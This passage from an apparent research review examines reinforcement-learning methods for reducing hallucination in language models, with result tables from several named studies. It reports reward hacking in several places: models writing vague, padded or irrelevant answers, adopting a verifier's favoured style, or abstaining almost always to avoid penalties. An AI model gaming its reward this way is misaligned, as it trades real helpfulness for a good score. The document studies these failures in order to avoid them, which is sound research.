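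Li and Ng argue next that a model must keep its outputs varied to find rare successes, and that this variety raises the risk of hallucination. Exploration is necessary, but their proof assumes a minimum probability for every unexplored answer rather than deriving one from the reward. The proof also does not show how varied the model's answers will be after training, when users can choose a lower temperature.

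Their last theorem is more solid. It covers models like Model A, which give one wrong answer all the probability and so get no gradient from a right-or-wrong reward. To fix this, Li and Ng propose rewarding individual reasoning steps, so that an answer can receive some reward without being completely right.

### When the reward score is unreliable

All of this takes the reward as given. When a learned reward model supplies it, the score is only a stand-in for quality, and according to course slides by Lambert, optimising it first improves the real objective and then makes it worse. Noise in the scores is part of the problem. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, and the models gave clearly different scores to a single answer about who created Superman.

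Optimisation moves a policy towards options with high scores, and some scores are high only by luck. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with three options that differ in true reward and in how noisy their scores are. They drew 1,000 sets of scores and optimised a policy for each. The policy was worse than choosing at random in 39% of cases. This fell to 0.15% when the method accounted for the uncertainty in each score.

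For language models their method multiplies the KL cost of each answer by $\sigma^2$, the variance of its reward score. The policy then pays more for moving towards an answer whose score is doubtful. They give the optimum as

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(y)}\right),$$

with $\hat R$ the estimated reward. This is exact if all answers to a prompt have the same variance, which then simply multiplies $\beta$. In the earlier example, doubling the variance from 1 to 2 cuts the factor of 10 to 3.2, and the optimum becomes 48% right, 42% wrong and 10% abstaining. If the scores were in fact correct, that caution has cost a good many right answers.

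If the variance differs between answers to the same prompt, the formula needs a correction. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 replaces $\hat R(y)$ with $\hat R(y)-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a constant chosen for each prompt. Without $\lambda$, adding the same bonus to every answer would change the policy, and among answers with equal negative scores the formula would favour the one with the most uncertain score. Even with the correction, an answer with a more uncertain score needs a higher score to gain the same amount.

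Banerjee and colleagues also prove, for a related version with a quadratic limit on how far the policy can move, that the variance-aware policy is no more likely than the ordinary one to perform worse than the reference model. The theorem does not cover average performance. The variance-aware policy is allowed to move no further than the ordinary one, and they acknowledge that ignoring the uncertainty may earn more reward when the scores happen to be accurate.

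In the experiments they trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and 80 with the variance-aware version, for each of seven pairings of a language model with a source of rewards. The language models were GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B, all small. Average rewards were statistically indistinguishable between the two methods in every pairing. But the variance of the rewards was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the new method, and the estimated risk of doing worse than the reference model fell in all seven pairings. For GPT-2, scored by an ensemble of ten reward models, the risk fell from 29% to 5%. The smallest relative improvement was from 48% to 41%, for Mistral-7B with scores from Gemini 1.5 Flash.

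The lower variance could come from varying the KL penalty with the reward variance $\sigma^2$, or from a heavier penalty overall. In the algorithm as written, the KL coefficient is 1 for ordinary PPO and $\sigma^2$ for the new method. On a scale from 1 to 100, $\sigma^2$ can easily be well above 1, and a heavier penalty would by itself hold the policies closer to their common starting point. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the scale to 1–10, the new method's advantage in variance shrank from a factor of about 4.5 to 1.8, which fits either explanation. Comparing the new method with a uniform penalty of the same average strength would help distinguish them.

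A more basic limit for hallucination is that none of the seven pairings used a reward that checked facts. In six of them, the reward was a model's estimate of a text's aesthetic value. The experiments reduced the variance of the rewards, but they do not show whether users would get more consistent or more accurate answers. The theory also assumes that errors in the scores average out to zero. If the people who compared the answers preferred confident prose, ten reward models trained on their choices may all overrate the same confident falsehood. Their scores would be similar, so the estimated variance would be low and the method would treat the inflated score as reliable.

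## Experiments that reward the whole answer

A reward can also come from checking facts. The model writes an answer, a verifier compares it with documents or a known solution, and the whole answer gets one score. In experiments on small open models, this training cut the rate of false statements by a third or more. Most of the reduction seems to have come from models leaving out doubtful claims rather than learning new facts. With some rewards, models also learned to write short, vague or irrelevant answers that contained few errors.

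### One contradiction fails the answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested a two-valued reward called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). They used GPT-4.1 to select prompts whose replies contained checkable facts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each prompt, they searched Google using its WildChat reply as the query and stored up to ten web pages, dropping prompts with fewer than three pages. They did this before training because searching the web for every new answer would have slowed training down.

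During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. A keyword search retrieves the eight stored passages that best match each answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer against them for contradictions. The answer earns 1 if Qwen3-32B finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, however good the rest of the answer is. For example, an answer that dates an event to 2022 earns 0 if a passage dates it to 2023. GRPO with a KL penalty then updates the model.

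Chen and colleagues describe the reward as 1 only for an entirely correct answer, but they instruct the verifier to accept claims that the passages don't mention. An answer with an invented detail about an obscure person can therefore still receive the full reward. Omissions don't count as errors either, so "I don't know", which contradicts nothing, receives the same reward as a correct answer.

They compared this reward with four alternatives on Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model. For SFT, they sampled eight answers to each prompt from the starting model and trained on the most factual one. For DPO, they paired answers of similar length that differed most in factuality. The other two used GRPO with different rewards. One was a language model's rating of the answer's overall quality from 0 to 10. The other was VeriScore, which splits the answer into claims and gives the share that the documents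 support.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Long answers: wrong claims | Short questions: wrong answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL, quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The long answers are biographies and descriptions of other subjects, many of them obscure. Their denominator is the total number of claims. The short questions come from PopQA, which asks about subjects of varying fame, and GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test. Their denominator is the total number of questions, including any the model declines to answer. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares answers to general requests with those of a reference model, so a lower score suggests less helpful answers.

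Rewarding overall quality made the long answers less accurate, which supports Schulman's warning about rewarding what sounds convincing. In one example from Chen and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 points out of 10.

On long answers, Binary RAR beat VeriScore by only 3 points. The gap is much larger on short questions, probably because Binary RAR gives "I don't know" full reward, while VeriScore finds no supported claims in it to count. Training with VeriScore also lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, compared with less than one point for Binary RAR. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, VeriScore lowered it by only 3.3 points, so this side effect varies considerably between models.

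The biographies provide the best evidence that the training selectively removed wrong claims. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

### What the model gives up on short questions

Chen and colleagues report the share of wrong answers on PopQA and the model's accuracy when it attempts an answer, which rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The shares of correct answers and unattempted questions follow from these figures.

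| PopQA, abstention allowed | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| After Binary RAR | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a right answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. For every 100 questions, training removes 44.4 wrong answers and loses 2.4 right ones, which changes the score by $44.4c-2.4$. Training therefore improves the score when $c$ exceeds about 0.05, that is, unless a wrong answer does almost no harm. On GPQA, the threshold is about 0.21, because training removed 21.7 wrong answers and lost 4.6 right ones.

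The model lost 2.4 right answers per 100 questions when it began declining more of them. If it had picked the extra questions to decline at random from those it used to attempt, it would have lost about 10, so it must have had some information about which of its answers were doubtful.

Chen and colleagues also told the models to answer every PopQA question with their best guess. Accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. By this measure, the model had neither learned facts nor forgotten them, and it gave fewer wrong answers because it declined questions that it would still answer when told to guess. Forcing it to answer the 55.2% of questions it had declined would raise the share of right answers by only about 2.6 percentage points, so about one in twenty of the withheld guesses was correct.

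On PopQA, the share of attempted answers that were wrong fell from 78% to 60%. This is better than the extreme case in which training changes only how readily a model answers and that share stays fixed. But the trained model was still wrong more often than right when it chose to answer.

### Short, vague and irrelevant answers

Only the KL penalty stops a model trained with Binary RAR from declining every question. Chen and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, $\beta$. At 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything, and its AlpacaEval score fell. At 0.003, its answers stayed informative. However, their main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without this collapse, and only the run on the 4B model used 0.003. The safe value may depend on the model, in which case developers would have to find it by trial and error.

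Three other forms of the reward did more damage to general helpfulness. The first gave an answer 1 if its VeriScore was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The second was the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, which led the model to write true statements that were less relevant to the question. The third was a rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier, and the model learned to write in the style that the verifier rated highly.

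Chen and colleagues conclude that the reward has to be binary and has to judge the answer as a whole. The evidence that it has to be binary is fairly weak. In the version with a 0.5 cut-off, an answer can pass with nearly half its claims unsupported, so that version differs from Binary RAR in strictness as well as in how it finds errors. The rating from 0 to 10 is the closest comparison, since it keeps the verifier and changes only the scale.

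In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a separate project at Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) kept a graded reward and added terms to block each way of cheating. Without these terms, an early version of their model answered a question about who Leon Wildes was by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was accurate and detailed, but most of it had nothing to do with Wildes. The researchers point out that, in the extreme case, a model could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

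Suppose an answer $y$ contains $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support in web search results. Their reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{I}(y\succ y_0).$$

The first term is the answer's precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further fact add less than the one before. In the third, $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to $y_0$, the starting model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Checking one answer with the original VeriScore software took about two minutes, which is too slow for RL. Running the steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds.

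The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned it on its own most factual answers, and then trained it with GRPO. The results below are averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
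| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues looked at the answers, they found them padded with true but general statements. Adding the relevance term fixed most of this but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

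The number of supported claims rose, although rewarding precision alone might be expected to shorten answers, since one safe fact scores 100%. The 1 in the denominator may partly explain this. A single correct claim earns only 0.5, four earn 0.8 and fifty earn 0.98, so the first term discourages very short answers. That term also gives "I don't know" a score of 0, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. The reward therefore trains a model to choose its claims carefully but gives it little reason to abstain.

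The detail term is less important than the description of the method suggests. The main model, which cut the average hallucination rate from 55.0% to 31.9% of claims, has $\lambda=0$, so its reward contains only precision and relevance. At $\lambda=0.01$, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, no more than a gain of a quarter of a percentage point in precision would. The difference between the second and third rows of the table may therefore be partly due to chance variation between runs.

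A model's precision can rise without the model learning more facts. On the hard tier of FACTORY, a set of human-checked prompts, the 8B model's precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which has more than eighty times as many parameters, scored 22.3% on the same prompts. An 8B model with no search tool is unlikely to have learned more obscure facts from about 7,000 training prompts than DeepSeek-V3 has. It more likely learned to make safer claims. GPT-4o preferred the 8B model's answers on this set only 47.1% of the time.

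Given these results, VeriScore with the relevance term would have been a fairer baseline for Binary RAR. As Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it, the baseline they used rewarded factuality without that term, which makes it close to the precision-only reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rejected because it made answers less useful. With the term, VeriScore might not have lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval. Binary RAR is still simpler, and its verifier is two to four times faster because it reads the whole answer at once.

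### A separate score for abstaining

Binary RAR gives abstentions the same reward as right answers, while a reward for correctness alone gives them the same reward as wrong ones. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It compares this three-valued reward with a binary one that gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers.

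In the earlier group of eight sampled answers, with one right, four wrong and three abstentions, the three-valued reward has a mean of −0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.70. The right answer therefore has an advantage of +1.98, each abstention +0.54 and each wrong answer −0.90. If instead five answers are right, one is wrong and two are abstentions, the mean is +0.5 and each abstention has an advantage of −0.71. An abstention therefore has a positive advantage on a question the model usually gets wrong and a negative advantage on one it usually gets right.

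An abstention always scores below a right answer, but its advantage is negative only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, which agrees with the answering threshold of 0.5 that these payoffs imply. Wei and colleagues describe this slightly differently, saying that any group with at least one right answer penalises abstention. In the first group above, however, training makes abstention more likely even though one answer was right.

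They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B as shares of all questions, averaged over the four sets. R-Tuning is a form of SFT that trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it can't answer.

| Training | Without documents: right / wrong | With documents: right / wrong |
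|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% / 53.1% | 37.7% / 54.1% |
| SFT | 24.8% / 75.2% | 41.1% / 58.9% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% / 33.5% | 40.1% / 48.8% |
| RL, binary reward | 36.7% / 63.3% | 52.2% / 47.7% |
| RL, three-valued reward | 31.0% / 20.5% | 44.4% / 18.8% |

Without documents, the results resemble Binary RAR's on PopQA. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half, but it also reduced right answers by about one per 100 questions. With documents, right answers also increased. The supplied pages often contain the answer, so the model can improve by reading them better, without learning more facts.

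The binary reward produced more right answers both with and without documents. With documents, the three-valued reward gave 7.8 fewer right answers per 100 questions but also 28.9 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.27 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Without documents, that threshold is 0.13. The main measure that Wei and colleagues use, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, is the average of the three-valued reward. Ranking methods by this measure favours the method trained on it, so the separate shares are more informative.

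They also varied the reward for abstaining, which lets us check the threshold formula against a real model. These are the results on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold in theory | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions rise with the reward, as they should. If the model followed the formula exactly, the answers it gave up between the second row and the third would have had a 50% to 75% chance of being right. It gave up a net 9.7 answers per 100 questions, and 6.1 of those (63%) were right. Between the first row and the second, the prediction is 25% to 50%, but only 1.1 of the 8.6 answers it gave up (13%) were right. So the model with the penalty for abstaining still answered many questions it was unlikely to get right. This check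 is rough because it uses net changes between separately trained models, but it suggests that the payoffs move behaviour in the right direction without setting it precisely.

Adjusting the reward for questions the model couldn't answer did not help. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and labeled the question unanswerable if all 256 were wrong. Abstaining on those questions then received a reward of 1. On CRAG, wrong answers rose slightly, from 19.4% to 21.9%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date as the model changed.

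### How good were the supervised baselines?

In most of these comparisons, RL beats supervised training by a wide margin. Some of that margin comes from how the researchers built the supervised data.

In the Binary RAR experiments, SFT and DPO used answers that the starting model had generated before training, while RL generated and scored new answers throughout training, about 256,000 over 2,000 steps. Each SFT target was the best of eight answers from a model whose claims were mostly wrong, so the targets contained many errors. The prompts were also ordinary chat requests, for which "I don't know" is rarely the most factual of eight replies, so it isn't surprising that SFT barely changed how often the model abstained on PopQA.

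The R-Tuning baseline in the TruthRL experiments has a different weakness. It treated a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. A model that gets a question right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 samples, so R-Tuning would usually train it to answer that question. The three-valued reward instead favours abstaining whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

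In tests of a method called CASAL, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that supervised training looks much better with a stricter label. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled it known if at least seven were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They dropped questions that met neither threshold, and used the same labels for their SFT, DPO and GRPO baselines.

CASAL trains one layer of the model to separate known questions from unknown ones, without a reward or example answers. Yang and colleagues recorded that layer's activations at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. They averaged the activations for known and unknown questions separately, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that separates them. Then they trained the layer to push activations for unknown questions further towards the unknown side, and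 those for known questions the other way. After training, the model answered known questions much as before and declined more of the unknown ones.

Their hallucination rate is the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer, so it can't be compared with the figures in the tables above. On PopQA questions held out from training, the rate fell from 74.4% to 24.0% with SFT, 24.9% with DPO, 24.2% with GRPO and 23.4% with CASAL. On questions from the web portion of TriviaQA, it fell from 50.7% to between 32.4% and 35.4% with all four methods. The differences between the methods are mostly within the reported margins of error. With the same clear labels, supervised training reduced hallucination about as much as RL did.

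The side effects were also similar. Accuracy on PopQA questions that the model knew fell from 91% to between 81% and 86%, and was lowest with GRPO.

CASAL's advantage is efficiency. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the other three methods trained on 12,800, and it needed about a thirtieth as much computation per token as LoRA, a common way of training a small number of added weights. GRPO did better in one TriviaQA experiment, where it brought the rate on the training questions down to 14.0%, against 18.2% for CASAL. Still, the fact that 640 examples are enough supports Schulman's belief that models already carry some signal of what they know, so training only has to connect that signal to the decision to answer.

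Yang and colleagues report that training with CASAL on TriviaQA reduced hallucination on a different dataset, EntityQA, from 50.7% to 11.7%. But the starting hallucination rate and accuracy they give for EntityQA match those for the TriviaQA web questions to the second decimal place, and elsewhere they give EntityQA's starting accuracy as 88.6%, not 95.8%. This looks like a copying error, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

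An answer that begins as an abstention can still contain a false statement. Yang and colleagues print ten answers sampled from the trained model to a question about the genre of the song "I Wanna Be a Hippy". In several, the model declines properly, but in others it first fails to find the song and then attributes it to Technotronic instead of Technohead, the actual artist.

There is still some evidence that RL is better at teaching a model when to answer and when to decline. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the starting model got 83.0% right, but Wei and colleagues' R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the questions and got only 2.4% right. The model trained with the three-valued reward scored 84.6%. The plain SFT model fell to 16.3%, which suggests that training on bare answers damaged its ability to reason. This damage may also partly explain its poor results elsewhere.

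The evidence on DPO is mixed. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with documents, it reduced wrong answers only from 54.1% to 51.1%. Repeating it with new pairs brought them down to 31.7% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised them to 42.8%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that DPO reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as GRPO's 68.1%. DPO's win rate was much lower, 37.8% against 54.4%, but its pairs reflected precision alone, while GRPO's reward included relevance. When GRPO was also rewarded for precision alone, its win rate fell to 43.5%. About two thirds of GRPO's apparent advantage over DPO in helpfulness therefore came from the reward rather than the algorithm.

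### Graders, stopping rules and model size

The evidence that general skills survived Binary RAR is partly a result of the rule for stopping runs. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped a run if any of their benchmarks for general ability fell by more than 10%, then reported results on those same benchmarks, so a model that passed the rule can't have lost much on them. The rule did not prevent a larger loss in the VeriScore run, which they stopped at 1,000 steps and which still ended up 23% down on AlpacaEval. Tests that played no part in the decision to stop would better show what the training had damaged.

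All the main results depend on other language models to judge the answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used no human checks, which were earlier estimated to cost $4 per long answer. They acknowledge that training may have fitted the model to quirks of their verification software, and they tried to limit this by using different models for training and testing. Wei and colleagues had three models from different developers grade the CRAG answers, and the share of wrong answers from the model trained with the three-valued reward ranged from 18.2% to 20.2%. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned to suit one judge, though all three judges could share the same errors.

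The choice of verifier can matter more than any other part of the training design. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model verifier with a simple rule-based one, the model learned to abstain almost every time. Wrong answers fell to 3.6% of the questions, which would have ranked this model best on hallucination rate alone, but their figures imply that right answers fell to about zero. A likely reason is that a string-matching rule rejects correct answers with unexpected wording, so attempting an answer nearly always loses a point.

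Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the benefit seems to shrink as models grow. On CRAG with documents, the three-valued reward raised the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones by 31.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 10.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 8.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B. The larger models made fewer errors to begin with, so there were fewer to remove. All of these models are far smaller than current frontier systems. In each study, the researchers also built and tuned the baselines they compared their own method against.

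A score for the whole answer also does not measure the reasoning behind it. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the model is asked how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. It finds no document that mentions a win and concludes that the answer is zero. The judge rightly marks this as correct, but the same reasoning would have given zero if she had won and the documents had left it out. Wei and colleagues tried three ways of adding a reward for reasoning quality. Only one improved the reasoning, raising its score from 56.6 to 59.1, and it lowered the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones by about a point.

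## Experiments that reward single steps, claims and tokens

A score for a whole answer gives the same credit to every sentence in it, true or false. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output earned its reward. Several groups have tried to solve it by scoring single sentences, facts or corrections. In the clearest test, rewarding single facts instead of the whole answer raised precision by about two to four percentage points. These studies also report larger improvements, but much of that gain has other causes, such as a reward for declining to answer.

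### One false sentence in five

Suppose a model answers a question in five sentences and the fourth is false. If the reward is the share of true sentences, the answer scores 0.8. GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage. If three other answers to the same prompt score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the advantage is +1.41, and training makes the false sentence more likely along with the true ones. If the other three all score 1, the advantage is −1.73, and training makes all five sentences less likely, including the four true ones.

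| Reward | Advantage of the four true sentences | Advantage of the false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, against weaker answers | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Whole answer, against perfect answers | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Each sentence separately, +1 or −1 | +1 | −1 |

Whole-answer training can still identify the false sentence by averaging over many samples, because answers that contain it score 0.2 lower, other things being equal. But random variation in the other four sentences obscures this difference. If each of them is true 80% of the time, independently, they move the score by a standard deviation of 0.16. The problem is worse in longer answers. In an answer with 65 claims, one false claim lowers the score by only 0.015, while the other 64 move it by a standard deviation of 0.05. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a reasoning model may write 500 tokens for a school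 arithmetic problem and more than 30,000 for competition mathematics.

In this simple case the two kinds of reward push the model in the same direction on average, and scoring each sentence only removes noise. But real sentences affect one another. A wrong birthplace in the first sentence may lead to a wrong nationality in the third, and a reward that scores each sentence alone won't penalize the first sentence for the later mistake. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026), which rewards long texts segment by segment, includes a controlled baseline meant to separate the effect of better credit assignment from that of lower variance. It concludes that lower variance alone cannot explain its gains, but those gains are in writing quality and training efficiency rather than factual accuracy.

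### Checking the reasoning

Li and Ng wanted to score reasoning sentence by sentence because reasoning models did badly in their tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a judge model rated 53.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers truthful, against 45.2% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The gap was much wider between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (36.7%) and a Qwen 7B model trained on R1's outputs (6.9%). But the distilled model learned to reason through SFT, so its score is weak evidence about RL. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, however, beat GPT-4o on all three of Li and Ng's hallucination benchmarks.

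In HaluEval-QA, one of those benchmarks, a model chooses the correct answer from two candidates, so guessing should score about 50%. The Qwen model trained on R1's outputs scored 11.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 38.4%. Scores so far below chance suggest that many replies contained no usable choice, in which case the benchmark partly measures whether a model follows the answer format. Li and Ng also read 200 replies to questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to false reasoning steps. Because they picked only questions that R1 got wrong, the sample can show how R1 fails but not whether it fails more often than V3.

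Their remedy is Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). The model writes eight answers with reasoning, and HHEM-2.1, a model that checks statements against a text, compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores, plus 1 for a correct final answer, is the reward from which GRPO computes the answer's advantage $A$. FSPO then adjusts the advantage of each token according to its sentence:

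$$\hat A_t=\begin{cases}|A| & \text{if the passages support the sentence}\\ -|A| & \text{if they contradict it}\\ A & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the five-sentence answer with an advantage of −1.73, this rule gives each of the four true sentences +1.73 and the false one −1.73, if the checker judges all five correctly. The checker determines the sign of each value, and the comparison with other answers determines its size. Oddly, a true sentence therefore gains more in a very bad answer than in a slightly good one.

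Li and Ng write that a supported or contradicted sentence always gives the model something to learn from, even when the final answer is wrong. Their rule doesn't quite do this, because it leaves the advantage at zero whenever $A$ is zero. Model A, which answered "Sydney" all ten times, would learn something only if the reasoning in some of those answers scored better than in others. Li and Ng also argue that the sentence scores reduce gradient noise when right answers are rare, the problem their variance theorem describes, but they don't measure that noise.

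The training data combined 2,000 multi-step factual questions with about 8,500 mathematics problems, for which the training used ordinary GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Base rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 35.7% to 75.5% on the mathematics test MATH-500. These gains are relative to the untrained model, so they include any effect of the mathematics problems, which made up about four fifths of the data.

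*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also checks the reasoning but doesn't score its parts separately. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into atomic facts, short statements with one claim each, and compares them with Wikipedia. The total reward is the share of supported facts, from 0 to 1, plus 2 for a right answer, 1 for declining or −1 for a wrong answer, and 1 or −1 for the format. GRPO applies this total to every token, so a false step in a good answer still gets a positive advantage. Given the rewards for right answers, refusals and errors, the model should answer only when it is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

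They tested the method on 300 questions from SimpleQA. The share of right answers below is what remains after subtracting errors and refusals.

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| SFT | 7.7% | 83.3% | 9.0% |
| DPO | 4.0% | 88.0% | 8.0% |
| RL, three-valued reward | 1.3% | 61.0% | 37.7% |
| RL, KnowRL | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |

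KnowRL cut a 7B model's wrong answers by about 20 percentage points, but refusals rose by the same amount and the number of right answers stayed at five. Another 7B model, Skywork-OR1, went from seven right answers to six. A 14B model went from 11 right answers to 16, and its errors fell from 83.0% to 68.3%.

The supervised baselines' results fit Schulman's argument about imitation. Ren and colleagues trained them on correct answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and both models then gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The three-valued reward comes from Wei and colleagues' TruthRL experiments. KnowRL gave only ten fewer wrong answers in 300 than training with that reward, a difference that could easily be chance. KnowRL also has a higher answering threshold, two thirds instead of one half, which should increase refusals even without any check of the reasoning.

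### Putting the reward on a single fact

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduces Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), which attaches rewards to individual claims. The model being trained checks its own answers. It splits each answer into sentences and the sentences into atomic facts, compares the facts with relevant Wikipedia text, and labels each one as correct, wrong or unverifiable, with separate labels for correct and wrong facts that it hedged. It also rates how informative each fact is on a scale of 1 to 5.

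A correct fact earns a positive reward and a false or unverifiable one earns a negative reward, and both are larger for more informative facts. Text-matching software finds where the fact ends in the answer and places the reward on its last token. Another reward for informative sentences discourages empty answers. Wen and colleagues train with PPO, which credits each token with rewards that come after it, so the penalty for a later mistake can also count against an earlier one.

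The researchers trained models with RLFH on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining several facts. They tested the models on other HotpotQA questions, SQuADv2 questions and requests for biographies, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Average precision across the three sets rose from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. SFT and DPO versions of an earlier factuality method brought Llama to 65.3% and 64.5%. The SFT model's answers also became very brief, with 5.7 correct facts per biography compared with 17.3 for RLFH.

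The two RLFH models improved in different ways. On HotpotQA, Llama's correct facts per answer rose from 4.6 to 6.2, while its wrong facts fell from 2.4 to 2.1. Qwen became more cautious. On biography requests, its wrong facts fell from 23.1 to 15.5 and its correct facts from 20.9 to 17.5, and the share of requests it answered fell from 73% to 59%.

### Reading the reward from the model's activations

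Checking every claim against documents takes a lot of work. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire replaced most of that work with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, and estimates some property of the text. The researchers used Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, label about five million names, dates and other checkable items in Gemma's answers, then trained the probes to predict such labels.

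The method has these steps:

1. Gemma writes a long answer. One probe finds the checkable claims, and another flags those it considers at least 70% likely to be false.
2. Gemma sees a flagged claim and chooses to maintain, correct or retract it, then writes a short continuation that does so. It makes 32 attempts for each claim.
3. One of two further probes estimates whether the correction or retraction worked. That estimate is the main part of the reward. The original Gemma also checks that the text is readable and specific, and a retraction can earn at most 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a correction.
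4. RL makes the better attempts more likely.

Training therefore rewards how the model deals with one doubtful claim. It never directly rewards the truth of the first draft.

Prasad and colleagues measure each reduction as a percentage of the original model's false claims, which average about 17.5 per answer. Policy reduction is the fall in false claims when the trained model writes without help. In-context reduction is the further fall when the system inserts corrections as the model writes, because the model writes more cautiously once they are in its context. Direct reduction is the false claims that the corrections fix or retract, minus the true claims they spoil. Overall reduction is the sum of the three. Where Prasad and colleagues give only the total, the parts in this table are calculated from their claim counts.

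| System | Overall | Policy | In-context | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, corrections inserted | 58% | 10% | 35% | 13% |
| SFT, corrections inserted | 39.4% | −0.01% | 32.9% | 7.8% |
| Original model, corrections inserted | 31% | 0% | 26% | 5% |
| RL, corrections kept separate | 31% | 10% | 0% | 21% |
| SFT, corrections kept separate | 9.6% | −0.01% | 0% | 10.9% |

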